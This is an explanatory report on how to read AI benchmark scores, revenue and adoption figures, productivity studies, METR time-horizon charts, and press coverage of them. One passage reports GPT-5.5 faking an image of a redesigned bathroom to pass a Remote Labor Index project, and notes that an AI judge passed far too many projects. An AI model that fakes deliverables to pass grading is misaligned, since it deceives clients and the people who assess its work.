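The 2.5% figure was repeated elsewhere, with United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* saying that AI agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks". That was roughly right for these 240 projects at the time, but the projects are not a random sample of remote work. The researchers left out work that involves dealing with clients, working in a team or waiting for results, and anything their web-based viewer couldn't display well, such as back-end programming.

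The figure was also soon out of date. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some articles give 16.1% for Fable 5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that this earlier score covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives no confidence intervals for these rates. The usual formula gives a range of about 11% to 20% for Fable 5. Chance would not easily explain Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8, but it could easily explain the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

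Better models account for only part of the sixfold rise since 2025. The original agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. The spending limit per project also rose from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Nobody has published a test of the older models with the new set-up, so the size of each contribution is unknown.

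Human judges make the RLI slow and expensive to run, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate on four older models matched the human one. On newer models, the AI judge passed far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3% for human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A briefer who sees a high score on "real work" should find out whether people or software graded it.

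### Why one model scores 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 85% of comparisons on GDPval and completed 6% of projects on the RLI. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the two tests with a third, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them | Professionals wrote them, then made them harder for models | Real freelance projects |
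| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Short written answers | Designs, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length alone does not explain the difference. RLI projects take people four times as long as GDPval tasks, but APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks and only the middle score. Within the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success, if anything, rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music.

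The kind of output is a better explanation. AI models are generally weaker with images, video and 3D models than with text, and the RLI consists largely of visual and audio projects. The tools may also have held the agents back. For example, Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux desktop that the testers provided, so agents had to use a less capable alternative.

Neither score therefore estimates how much office work AI can do. GDPval is more relevant to a ministry that mostly produces briefings and spreadsheets, and the RLI is more relevant to an architecture practice or an animation studio.

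A score of 85% on GDPval doesn't mean that AI can do 85% of the work in the 44 occupations it covers, or $2.5 trillion worth of the work for which those occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. Those wages also cover tasks that GDPval leaves out, such as those that depend on talking to colleagues, unwritten knowledge, personal data or a company's own software. Each GDPval request also contains all the necessary context, and models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of it. The score also doesn't distinguish a slightly weaker slide deck from a mistake that would lose the firm a client.

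Brand and Burnham think progress on all three tests will correlate with real usefulness. They think AI that scored nearly perfectly would change how people in these professions work, with people spending more time delegating and checking, but that such scores would not show that AI could replace them.

### Scores in dollars

Some testers report the money a model would have earned. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from early 2025, uses more than 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork that paid $1 million in total, from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features. Kwa noted that a job's price did not predict whether models succeeded at it, although readers naturally assume that models master the cheaper jobs first. Price reflects urgency, bargaining and the supply of freelancers as well as difficulty, and a model may easily do work that people find difficult.

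If price doesn't predict success, a dollar total depends heavily on whether the model completes a few expensive jobs. In the first Remote Labor Index (RLI) results, GPT-5 completed four projects worth $1,180 in total, while Grok 4 completed five worth $858. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the available money, or $1,720. At least one project cost over $10,000, and an agent that completed only that project would have earned more than five times as much as Manus.

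The choice of formula also matters. Suppose a test has three projects that cost $100, $200 and $700 when people do them, and an agent completes only the first, for $10.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 1 of 3 projects | 33% |
| Average cost saving per project | (90% + 0% + 0%) / 3 | 30% |
| Share of dollars earned | $100 of $1,000 | 10% |
| Fall in the cost of the whole set | From $1,000 to $910 | 9% |

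The RLI's designers call the last measure "autoflation". Scale Labs' leaderboard defines "cost savings" as the average saving per project. A company could truthfully describe this one success as a 30% saving or a 9% saving, but a client's bill for all three projects would fall by 9%.

### Spending

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025 and that revenue at the leading AI companies grew at historically fast rates. Both are signs of confidence in AI, but they don't measure what it has produced.

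Young companies often announce annualised (or run-rate) revenue, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. If a company's revenue grows by 10% a month and reaches $1 billion in December, its annualised revenue is $12 billion, but it took in only about $7.5 billion over the calendar year. If the same growth continued, it would take in about $23.5 billion the following year. The $12 billion is therefore neither the company's actual revenue for the year nor a forecast for the next. It can also mislead if December included a large one-off contract, or if customers cancel.

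Adding up revenue across an industry counts some of it twice. If a legal software company charges law firms $100 million and pays $60 million of that to a model developer, the two companies report $160 million in combined revenue, although the law firms spent only $100 million. National accounts avoid this by counting value added, which is each company's sales minus what it buys from others.

Investment is spending that investors hope to recover. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for it. The same money can also be counted twice. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends it all on the chip maker's products, the $10 billion appears as investment in the developer and as revenue for the chip maker, before any outside customer has paid for anything. Adding the two to get "a $20 billion AI economy" would be wrong.

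Spending can also hide an effect. A company that gets the same work from a cheaper model spends less and loses nothing.

### Use

Generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI. This is good evidence that AI has spread quickly but weak evidence of how much people depend on it, because an adoption rate can count someone who asked one question last month the same as a programmer who uses an agent all day. Speed comparisons with older technologies also favour AI, since a new user today needs only a web page, while the first personal computer users had to buy a machine.

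Surveys of companies can also produce different adoption rates depending on whether they count firms or workers. Suppose an economy has 90 small firms with ten employees each and ten large firms with 1,000 each. Five per cent of the small firms and 60% of the large ones use AI. The share of firms using AI is then 10.5%, but these firms employ about 55% of workers. A newspaper could report either figure as "AI adoption by business". The 55% also overstates how many workers use AI themselves, because it counts everyone at a firm even if only one department has the software.

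AI use can also go unnoticed, because staff may paste work into a personal AI account without telling their employer, and people may not realise that their search engine or email program relies on a language model.

Companies that sell AI have an interest in reporting high figures. OpenAI reports on its GPT-5.5 launch page that more than 85% of its staff use Codex, its coding agent, every week, and that one employee saves five to ten hours a week on business reports. A briefer can use the first figure to illustrate heavy adoption. The second shouldn't be used to estimate the average time saved, because it comes from a single employee whose example OpenAI chose.

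### Productivity

Measuring AI's effect on productivity requires comparing results with what would have happened without AI. A randomised trial is the clearest way to do this, and METR ran the best-known one in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 39%.

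The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. This may matter more to executives than the slowdown itself, because many claims about time saved come from asking staff. If experienced people can mistake a slowdown for a speed-up in their own work, a survey in which employees report saving four hours a week needs independent support.

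The 19% figure is out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, says newer data suggest a material speed-up from more recent models. But METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, for two reasons.

One problem is selection, because some developers declined to take part in METR's study, or withheld certain tasks, when they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on four and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%. If she withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be only 7%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data showed.

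The other is that many developers now run several agents at once. If three tasks that used to take an hour each now take 90 minutes each but run at the same time, the time per task has gone up by half. But the developer finishes all three in 90 minutes instead of three hours.

#### From tasks to firms and countries

A large time saving on some tasks can reduce a country's total working hours only slightly. If AI halves the time needed for 10% of tasks, and 30% of workers use it for them, total hours fall by 1.5% (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3). Output rises only if people use the saved hours productively.

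In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) combined surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations with official records. Chatbot users reported saving around 3% of their working time, but the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents could do much, so they are better evidence of the delay between use and economic effect than of what AI does now.

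Freelance markets may react sooner because clients make a new hiring decision with each contract. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA that follows 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the job categories most exposed to language models. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful.

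In November 2026 OpenAI and Upwork published more positive research. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that demand is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. This can be true alongside the earlier finding, since clients may be dropping routine writing jobs while commissioning new work that involves AI. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the more positive finding.

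Neither study measures productivity. A client who stops hiring a translator may be getting the same translation from a chatbot, accepting a worse one or doing without. The Upwork figures do show why a low automation rate doesn't guarantee a small effect on jobs. Demand for freelancers can fall even when AI can't complete a project alone, because a client may be able to finish it with a chatbot's help.

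New technologies normally take time to spread through the economy. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades, because laws, habits and procedures had to change as well. They therefore treat adoption and GDP growth as lagging indicators. A flat productivity figure in 2026 is thus compatible with large gains later but doesn't predict them.

### The claim that 95% of company pilots fail

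In August 2025, news outlets reported that an MIT study had found that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The study was *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), from MIT's NANDA project. Its opening claim is that 95% of organisations, rather than 95% of pilots, were getting no return from generative AI.

In the first half of 2025, the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They didn't choose the companies at random. If the 5% success rate came from the interviews, it represents about three organisations. Even with a random sample of 52, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%.

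The 5% refers to custom or specialised AI tools. According to the report, 60% of organisations had evaluated such tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into production. On these figures, the failure rate for pilots is closer to 75% than 95%, because the 95% includes organisations that never ran a pilot.

Success meant that users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. That standard is demanding for a project a few months old. It is also subjective, and the developers in METR's study judged their own speed badly. A pilot would count as a failure if it saved staff some time without changing the accounts, or if the company stopped it early after learning at little expense that the idea didn't work, which is one purpose of a pilot.

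General-purpose chatbots did much better. About 40% of organisations had deployed them, and employees at over 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work. Headlines rarely mentioned these findings, though they are in the same report. The report recommends more agent-like systems as the remedy, and NANDA also develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents, so its researchers had a stake in the diagnosis.

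The evidence could support the modest claim that, in early 2025, few of the organisations interviewed had achieved a visible effect on profit with a specialised AI tool. It can't show that the models were incapable, since the obstacles might have been the companies' data, procedures or choice of projects. It also can't show that AI fails more often than other new software, because the study had no comparison group. The study also predates the models and agents that a board would be buying now.

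### Money as the common unit

One argument for measuring AI in money is that $2 billion is twice $1 billion, whereas the ratio between two benchmark scores depends on which questions the test designer chose. Money also has no maximum, so it doesn't saturate. The value of translation, programming and drug research can be added into one total, and boards and finance ministries already make other decisions in monetary terms. Revenue is also harder to game than a benchmark, because customers who keep paying for a year have usually found some use for the product.

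But the ratio applies to money, not ability. Lewis notes that the greatest footballers are only slightly better than ordinary professionals at measurable skills such as running speed, but can earn many times more over their lifetimes. He suggests this is partly because football is a tournament, in which winners who are only slightly better take most of the rewards. AI could work the same way. If one model is slightly better than its rival and most customers buy it, its revenue might be five times as large.

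Falling prices can also make revenue understate growth in the amount of work AI does. The cost of AI work of a fixed standard has been falling about 5- to 10-fold a year. If the price of a task drops to a fifth and customers buy three times as many tasks, revenue falls by 40%.

Regulation can have the same effect immediately. The export controls that interrupted the RLI's test of Fable 5 did not make the model less capable, but a company earns nothing from a model it has to withdraw. A rule can also raise revenue without any change in the technology, for instance if a health insurer starts paying for AI-assisted scans.

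Much of AI's benefit also doesn't appear in financial accounts. This includes consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Stanford HAI estimates that the surplus from generative AI in the United States had reached $172 billion a year by early 2026, or roughly $500 per resident. Such estimates usually depend on how much money people say they would accept to give up a service, so they are much less certain than sales figures. But leaving out the surplus means valuing free use at zero, which is certainly too low.

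Economic-value measures also leave out harms. If a criminal pays $20 for a subscription and uses it to steal $50,000, the developer's revenue rises by $20 and nobody subtracts the victim's loss. An ability that would help someone build a weapon may have no lawful buyers, so its market value could be zero even when it matters most to a government.

Autoflation avoids some of these problems by holding the projects and the quality standard fixed, much as a consumer price index tracks a fixed basket of goods. It changes with what AI can do and at what cost, and isn't affected by brand popularity or surges in investment. But it still depends on the prices that clients happened to pay freelancers, mostly in the five years before the test. It also leaves out the value of work that nobody would have commissioned until AI made it cheap, because every project in the set was already worth paying a person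 to do.

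## How non-experts read doubling times, charts and error bars

Economic statistics take years to show AI's effects, so people who want to know where AI is heading often turn to growth charts, the best known of which is METR's chart of time horizons. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), techno-optimists cite it as a sign that human-level AI is close, and people worried about AI safety cite it as evidence of coming catastrophe. Chief executives have radically changed their strategies because AI might eventually replace entire departments. The chart measures neither job losses nor the chance of catastrophe. Even readers who know that can misjudge how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, or think that an effect of the chart's axis is a fact about AI.

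### What a doubling time implies

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in *T* months.

| Doubling time | Growth per month | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 10% | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 5 months | 15% | 5.3-fold | 28-fold |
| 3.6 months | 21% | 10-fold | 100-fold |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over a given period, so doubling times of 7 months and 3.6 months sound fairly similar but lead to very different results. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* discusses a fall in the doubling time from 7 months to about 3.5. A writer could accurately say that the doubling time has halved, that progress is twice as fast, or that yearly growth has tripled. A board that hears all three may think they are different developments.

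A modest error in the doubling time soon produces a large error in the forecast. In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. Over two years, the central estimate gives 48-fold growth, but the ends of the interval give 23-fold and 113-fold. If a model can do a 40-hour task now, the forecast for two years from now ranges from tasks of 23 working weeks to tasks of 113. Over four years, the top of the range would be 24 times the bottom.

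An error in the starting point distorts a long-range forecast less than an error in the doubling time. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a 12-fold range. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow 12-fold in about 13 months, so this uncertainty moves the date of any later milestone by about a year, however distant the milestone is. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip's explainer for policymakers, advises watching the slope of the curve more than the current point on it, and this calculation supports that advice for long-range planning. An official who has to decide what a model could do this month still needs the current estimate.

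Units can cause as much confusion as rates. Using a seven-month doubling time, foxphilip projected that models would manage tasks lasting a week by 2028, a month by 2029 and a year by 2031. In November 2026, Faisal relayed news that models could already complete tasks of about a working week, which makes the projection look more than a year too slow. Most of that gap comes from two meanings of "week". The projected dates all fit clock time, in which a week has 168 hours, if the starting point is Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. At the same rate, models would have reached a 40-hour working week in early 2027, so the projection was only months too slow.

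### Errors that compound at each step

Failure rates also compound. If an agent has to get every step right and can't correct its mistakes, a small chance of failure at each step becomes a large chance of failing a long task.

| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
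| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

A system that is 99% accurate at each step fails nearly two times in three on a 100-step job, though an executive who hears "99% accurate" may picture one that almost never fails. The last column shows that each time the failure rate halves, the agent can handle a job about twice as long. An improvement from 99% to 99.5%, which looks trivial on a benchmark chart, therefore roughly doubles the time horizon.

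Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes. An agent that fixes nine out of ten would raise a 99% success rate per step to 99.9%, and would finish the 100-step job about 90% of the time. The simple calculation therefore illustrates the risk of unsupervised work, but doesn't predict how any particular product will perform.

Toby Ord has proposed a version of this model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites his finding that METR's data fit the model, and puts the 80% horizon at roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon. Ord's formula gives about a third, while METR's own curve, with the slope of 0.6 that fits Opus 4.6, gives only a tenth.

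The two curves diverge further at higher success rates. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon is 14 minutes on Ord's curve and 27 seconds on METR's. A confident claim about how long AI can work almost without error therefore depends mainly on which curve the analyst chose.

### What experiments on readers have found

People badly underestimate compound growth when they extrapolate by intuition. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, gave people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, and asked them to predict its value five years later. At the same rate it would reach roughly 20,000, but most people's answers were less than a tenth of that.

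In three American studies from March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that people tended to make the same mistake about the coronavirus, assuming that cases would grow by the same number each day. Warning them about this raised their estimates and their support for social distancing (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020).

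Wording also affects how well people understand growth. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, found that people made smaller errors when they saw doubling times instead of percentage growth rates. The typical participant also judged the benefit of a health measure correctly when it was described as time gained instead of cases avoided. A briefer can likewise describe uncertainty about AI in terms of time. "This uncertainty moves the date by about a year" is probably easier to use than "the estimate has a 12-fold range".

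Participants in these experiments misjudged a process whose growth rate they could take as given, at least for a while. But nobody can guarantee that AI will keep its growth rate, so a reader who can do the multiplication correctly still needs a reason to believe that the trend will last.

Logarithmic charts are hard to read. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020), American adults saw a chart of COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. About 84% of those who saw the linear scale answered a basic question about the chart correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one.

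Even trained scientists can misread logarithmic charts. In a survey of professional ecologists, 93% read linear charts correctly on the main measure, but only 56% read charts with two logarithmic axes correctly (Menge et al., 2018, *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*). It is less certain whether the choice of scale affects opinion. In Canada, Sevi and colleagues (2020) found that it didn't change people's support for COVID-19 confinement.

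Advisers sometimes leave out error ranges for fear of losing the reader's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Stating uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words. A numerical range such as "107 to 161 days" should therefore reduce trust less than a vague remark that the figure is uncertain.

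The participants in these studies were mostly members of the public, and the subjects were familiar ones such as pollution and disease. It is reasonable to infer that the results also apply to a minister or a board looking at an AI chart, but the studies did not test this.

### One trend on two axes

Lewis argues that the charts of the ECI and METR's time horizon are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. But the ECI has risen in a nearly straight line while the time horizon curves upwards, so a reader who sees both might conclude that one shows steady improvement and the other explosive growth.

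Suppose a developer releases five models, each scoring five ECI points above the last, and a five-point gain corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon, as it roughly did when the ECI launched.

| Model | ECI score | Time horizon | Increase in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 15 minutes | |
| B | 135 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| C | 140 | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| D | 145 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
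| E | 150 | 4 hours | 2 hours |

The ECI scores form a straight line on a chart. The hours curve steeply upwards, and the last increase is larger than all the earlier ones combined. On a logarithmic axis, the hours also form a straight line.

Lewis finds the same relationship in METR's own data, where a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of the tasks it solves. He suggests this is because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so steady gains in ability would appear as exponential gains in hours.

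He also points out that treating hours as a direct measure of ability gives an odd result. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the 426-minute gain would exceed all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. At the 80% success rate, the gain would be about 40% of all earlier progress, which is still hard to believe of a routine upgrade.

But hours can be the right unit for some questions. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and a manager deciding how large a task to delegate cares about hours. Lewis accepts that either reading fits the numbers. A briefer can use the steep curve to describe the size of tasks, but should not use it to describe how much more intelligent the models have become.

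#### The same choice inside the statistics

The axis also affects which curve fits the data best. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models. They estimated that growth had stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025, which made a plateau plausible.

METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a given percentage counted equally for weak and strong models. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizons themselves, which let the few longest ones dominate the fit. Their S-curve stopped accelerating in mid-2025, when the best horizons were around two hours. This type of curve is at half its maximum when it stops accelerating, so the fit implied a maximum of about four hours. Within weeks of the paper appearing, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

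The plateau in that fit was therefore wrong, but the researchers had said they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were, and they offered no forecast of their own. They were still right that a good fit to past data can't rule out a slowdown, because an exponential and the early part of an S-curve look almost the same until the S-curve bends.

Trend lines can also affect how readers interpret a chart. In *dprkay's Shortform* (November 2026), dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's internal AECI scores in several ways, including one without lines and one with only public models. METR's version emphasises a slope that became about 1.9 times as steep. The points also fit a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Before showing such a chart to a minister, an adviser could cover the lines and check whether the acceleration is still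 visible in the points.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the ECI's acceleration, from about 8 points a year to about 16, as a "striking structural break".

Ho and colleagues found almost the same change, a slope 1.95 times as steep as before. But their test counted only a doubling of the slope as an acceleration, so the result fell just short. An adviser could use this analysis to support either "progress nearly doubled in speed" or "the test detected no acceleration".

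The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after the break in the ECI, but this gap is only weak evidence against the explanation because a break estimated from a few leading models could easily be off by several months.

Lewis offers a different explanation, that harder tests were added to the data at about the same time. The ECI's newer benchmarks separate models more sharply than its older ones, and METR's suite has a similar shift. The trend steepens at about the point where models had mastered tasks of a few seconds, which make up about the first quarter of the score, and moved on to the longer HCAST tasks.

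A small calculation shows how this could create a bend. Suppose a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%. Its score rises five points on a test of single steps, but 25 points on a test of ten-step tasks, from 35% to 60%. If models improve steadily but the important part of the test changes from single steps to ten-step tasks, the scores will seem to accelerate. The ECI and the time horizon could then agree because they share a flaw, so their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

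WeirdML offers some support for this, because it is a single test and shows no acceleration in 2024. But the acceleration may still be real, if the newer tests separate models more sharply and the statistical method correctly allows for that.

A finding by Nguyen and Fithian is slight evidence that the recent faster growth isn't purely an artefact. On METR's tasks, models needed little extra ability to move from a 2-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. GPT-4-era models were in that range, and the faster growth since then has come mostly above it, where each doubling seems to take more ability. This should have made recent progress look slower, but the change of tests may still have made it look faster.

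The apparent trend also depends on which success rate a chart uses. foxphilip notes in a footnote that the acceleration is more ambiguous on METR's chart for 80% success. One commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* saw in that chart a stagnation after GPT-4, then rapid improvement, then a return to the earlier slope. The post itself predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November shows no sign of one so far.

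The evidence supports saying that leading models have improved faster on the available tests since 2024. It gives weaker support for saying that AI progress itself sped up by 40% or 90%, and a briefer shouldn't present the two charts as two independent pieces of evidence.

### What an error bar covers

METR's error bar for Opus 4.6 extends 7 hours below the estimate and 54 hours above it. The upper arm looks about eight times as long as the lower one on a linear axis, but only about twice as long on a logarithmic axis. It is this long mostly because too few tasks were hard enough to find the model's limit, but readers of the linear chart may think the model is probably much better than the estimate.

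The error bar also leaves out the uncertainty in the human times. ErnestScribbler found that including it makes METR's intervals 14% wider. This is small compared with the possible systematic errors, which this kind of error bar cannot show.

A test given to two models can show that one is better even if their error bars overlap, though many people assume it can't. Suppose model A solves 80 of 100 tasks and model B solves 70, all of which A also solves. Their separate 95% intervals run from 72% to 88% and from 61% to 79%, so they overlap. But A solved all ten of the tasks on which the results differed. If the models were equally good, a result that one-sided would occur about once in 500 tests.

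The opposite mistake is to dismiss changes that fall within the error bars, because such changes can still alter a trend if they follow a consistent pattern. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, the new horizons generally stayed within the old intervals (METR, 2026). But estimates for older models tended to fall while some for newer models rose, which made the trend steeper.

### How the press has told it

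In February 2026, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, a Sky News story carried by Coast FM, reported that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months and attributed this to METR. METR's figure refers to task length, and doubling that doesn't make a model twice as good, just as a runner who moves up from 5 kilometres to 10 isn't twice as good a runner.

Further down, the story explained the 50% success rate clearly and quoted METR's Joel Becker: "We're increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there." It then overcorrected, concluding that progress "could just as easily be slowing down". Becker was concerned about the very wide interval for one model. The trend was much more certain, and METR's interval for the recent doubling time excluded the older figure of seven months.

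Smaller websites have made simpler mistakes. *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* defines the time horizon as the length of task a model can "reliably complete", but then gives an example with a 50% success rate. The summary in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) states that the latest models solve eight-hour expert tasks in under two hours. This appears to confuse the length of the task with the time the model takes.

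MIT Technology Review's first article on the chart called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI", as quoted in The Star. Its second article followed METR's update in November 2026. In Newsroom America's summary, the main open question is how far progress on tasks that a program can check carries over to work where success is harder to define.

The November update also shows how selective a headline can be. Kinniment and colleagues' title stresses both rapid improvement and the growing difficulty of measuring it. Faisal's headline said that AI had finished "a Week's Worth of Human Work" but "Still Fails the Judgment Test", and it left out the success rate. Newsroom America opened by stressing that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. That count hid an improvement, which Newsroom America reported in its last paragraph: newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached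 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Reports on METR's study of Anthropic also blurred the difference between how much AI progress had sped up and how much of that speedup AI itself caused. Newsroom America describes a claim that AI might be speeding up AI progress by a factor of two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. If "most" means 60%, AI by itself raised the pace 1.6-fold, and a board deciding whether AI has started to improve itself needs that figure rather than the twofold total.

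### Documents written for governments

Official reports tend to be more careful, but each way of presenting progress has a cost.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 told policymakers that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR's usual figure, which is based on a 50% success rate, was around five hours for the best model at the end of 2025. The report's stricter standard avoids presenting a 50% success rate as competence, but it also makes AI look much less capable. An official who reads both figures without their success rates might think the experts disagree by a factor of ten.

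The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, which implies an eightfold increase in two years. A field-specific rate is more useful to a security official than a general one, but it should appear with the token limit used in testing, because the institute later found that a higher limit made the recent trend about 60% steeper.

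The OECD's *AI Capability Indicators* (2025) use five levels, rather than growth rates, to rate AI on nine human abilities, such as language, vision and social interaction. The top level is full human equivalence. A minister can see that AI is stronger in some areas than in others, which a single curve hides. But the levels are an ordinal scale, so level 3 doesn't mean that AI is three-fifths of the way to human ability. Models can also improve a great deal within a broad level for years, and a reader could mistake the unchanged rating for a standstill.

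### One set of facts, written three ways

A briefer could use the findings of late 2026 to alarm a minister without including a false number:

> AI systems have now completed software jobs that take a skilled person a full working week. Three years ago, the leading model could only complete jobs that take a person about four minutes. The length of job that AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, or a hundredfold every two years. At this pace, AI will finish two-year projects before the end of 2028.

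This version leaves out the success rate and carries one estimate of the pace forward for two years without a range. Another briefer could use the same body of evidence to reassure:

> The best AI systems still fail about half of the week-long software jobs in tests. When researchers asked AI to design new evaluations, they found none of them useful. AI was also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments, and OpenAI's models do worse on the real work of the company's employees than on easier test tasks. General indexes of AI capability show no break from their trend this year.

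Here the minister doesn't learn that the trend is steep, or that models have improved at designing evaluations. A fair version takes a little more space:

> In tests by the research group METR, the best AI systems succeed about half the time at software and research tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. In February the task length was about 12 hours, though METR has since changed the tests. Tasks at which the systems succeed four times in five are much shorter, probably four to ten hours. The length of task AI can complete has recently been doubling about every four months, with a plausible range of three and a half to just over five. If that continues for another year, the best systems will succeed half the time at tasks of five to eleven working weeks, but the pace could change. AI is weaker at work that calls for judgement, although it is improving there too. These tests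 do not measure how many jobs AI will replace.

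## Which measures track dangerous capabilities

A security minister needs to know how much damage AI could do, and the length of the software jobs it can finish is only indirect evidence of that. Direct evidence comes from testing risk-relevant capabilities, those that bear directly on serious harm, such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or automating AI research. These tests are slower and more expensive than ordinary benchmarks, and companies publish fewer of the results, so briefers are tempted to substitute a general metric, such as an ECI score.

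### Ability, uplift and harm

Figures about dangerous AI can measure what a model can do, how much it helps a real person cause harm, or how much harm remains after safeguards. Safeguards include the model's refusals, the developer's monitoring and the victim's own defences.

Suppose 1,000 amateurs try to break into company networks each year. Without AI, 1% succeed, and with a model's full help 3% would.

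| Situation | Attackers who get AI help | Successful break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 10 |
| AI without safeguards | 1,000 | 30 |
| AI whose safeguards turn away 80% of attackers | 200 | 14 |

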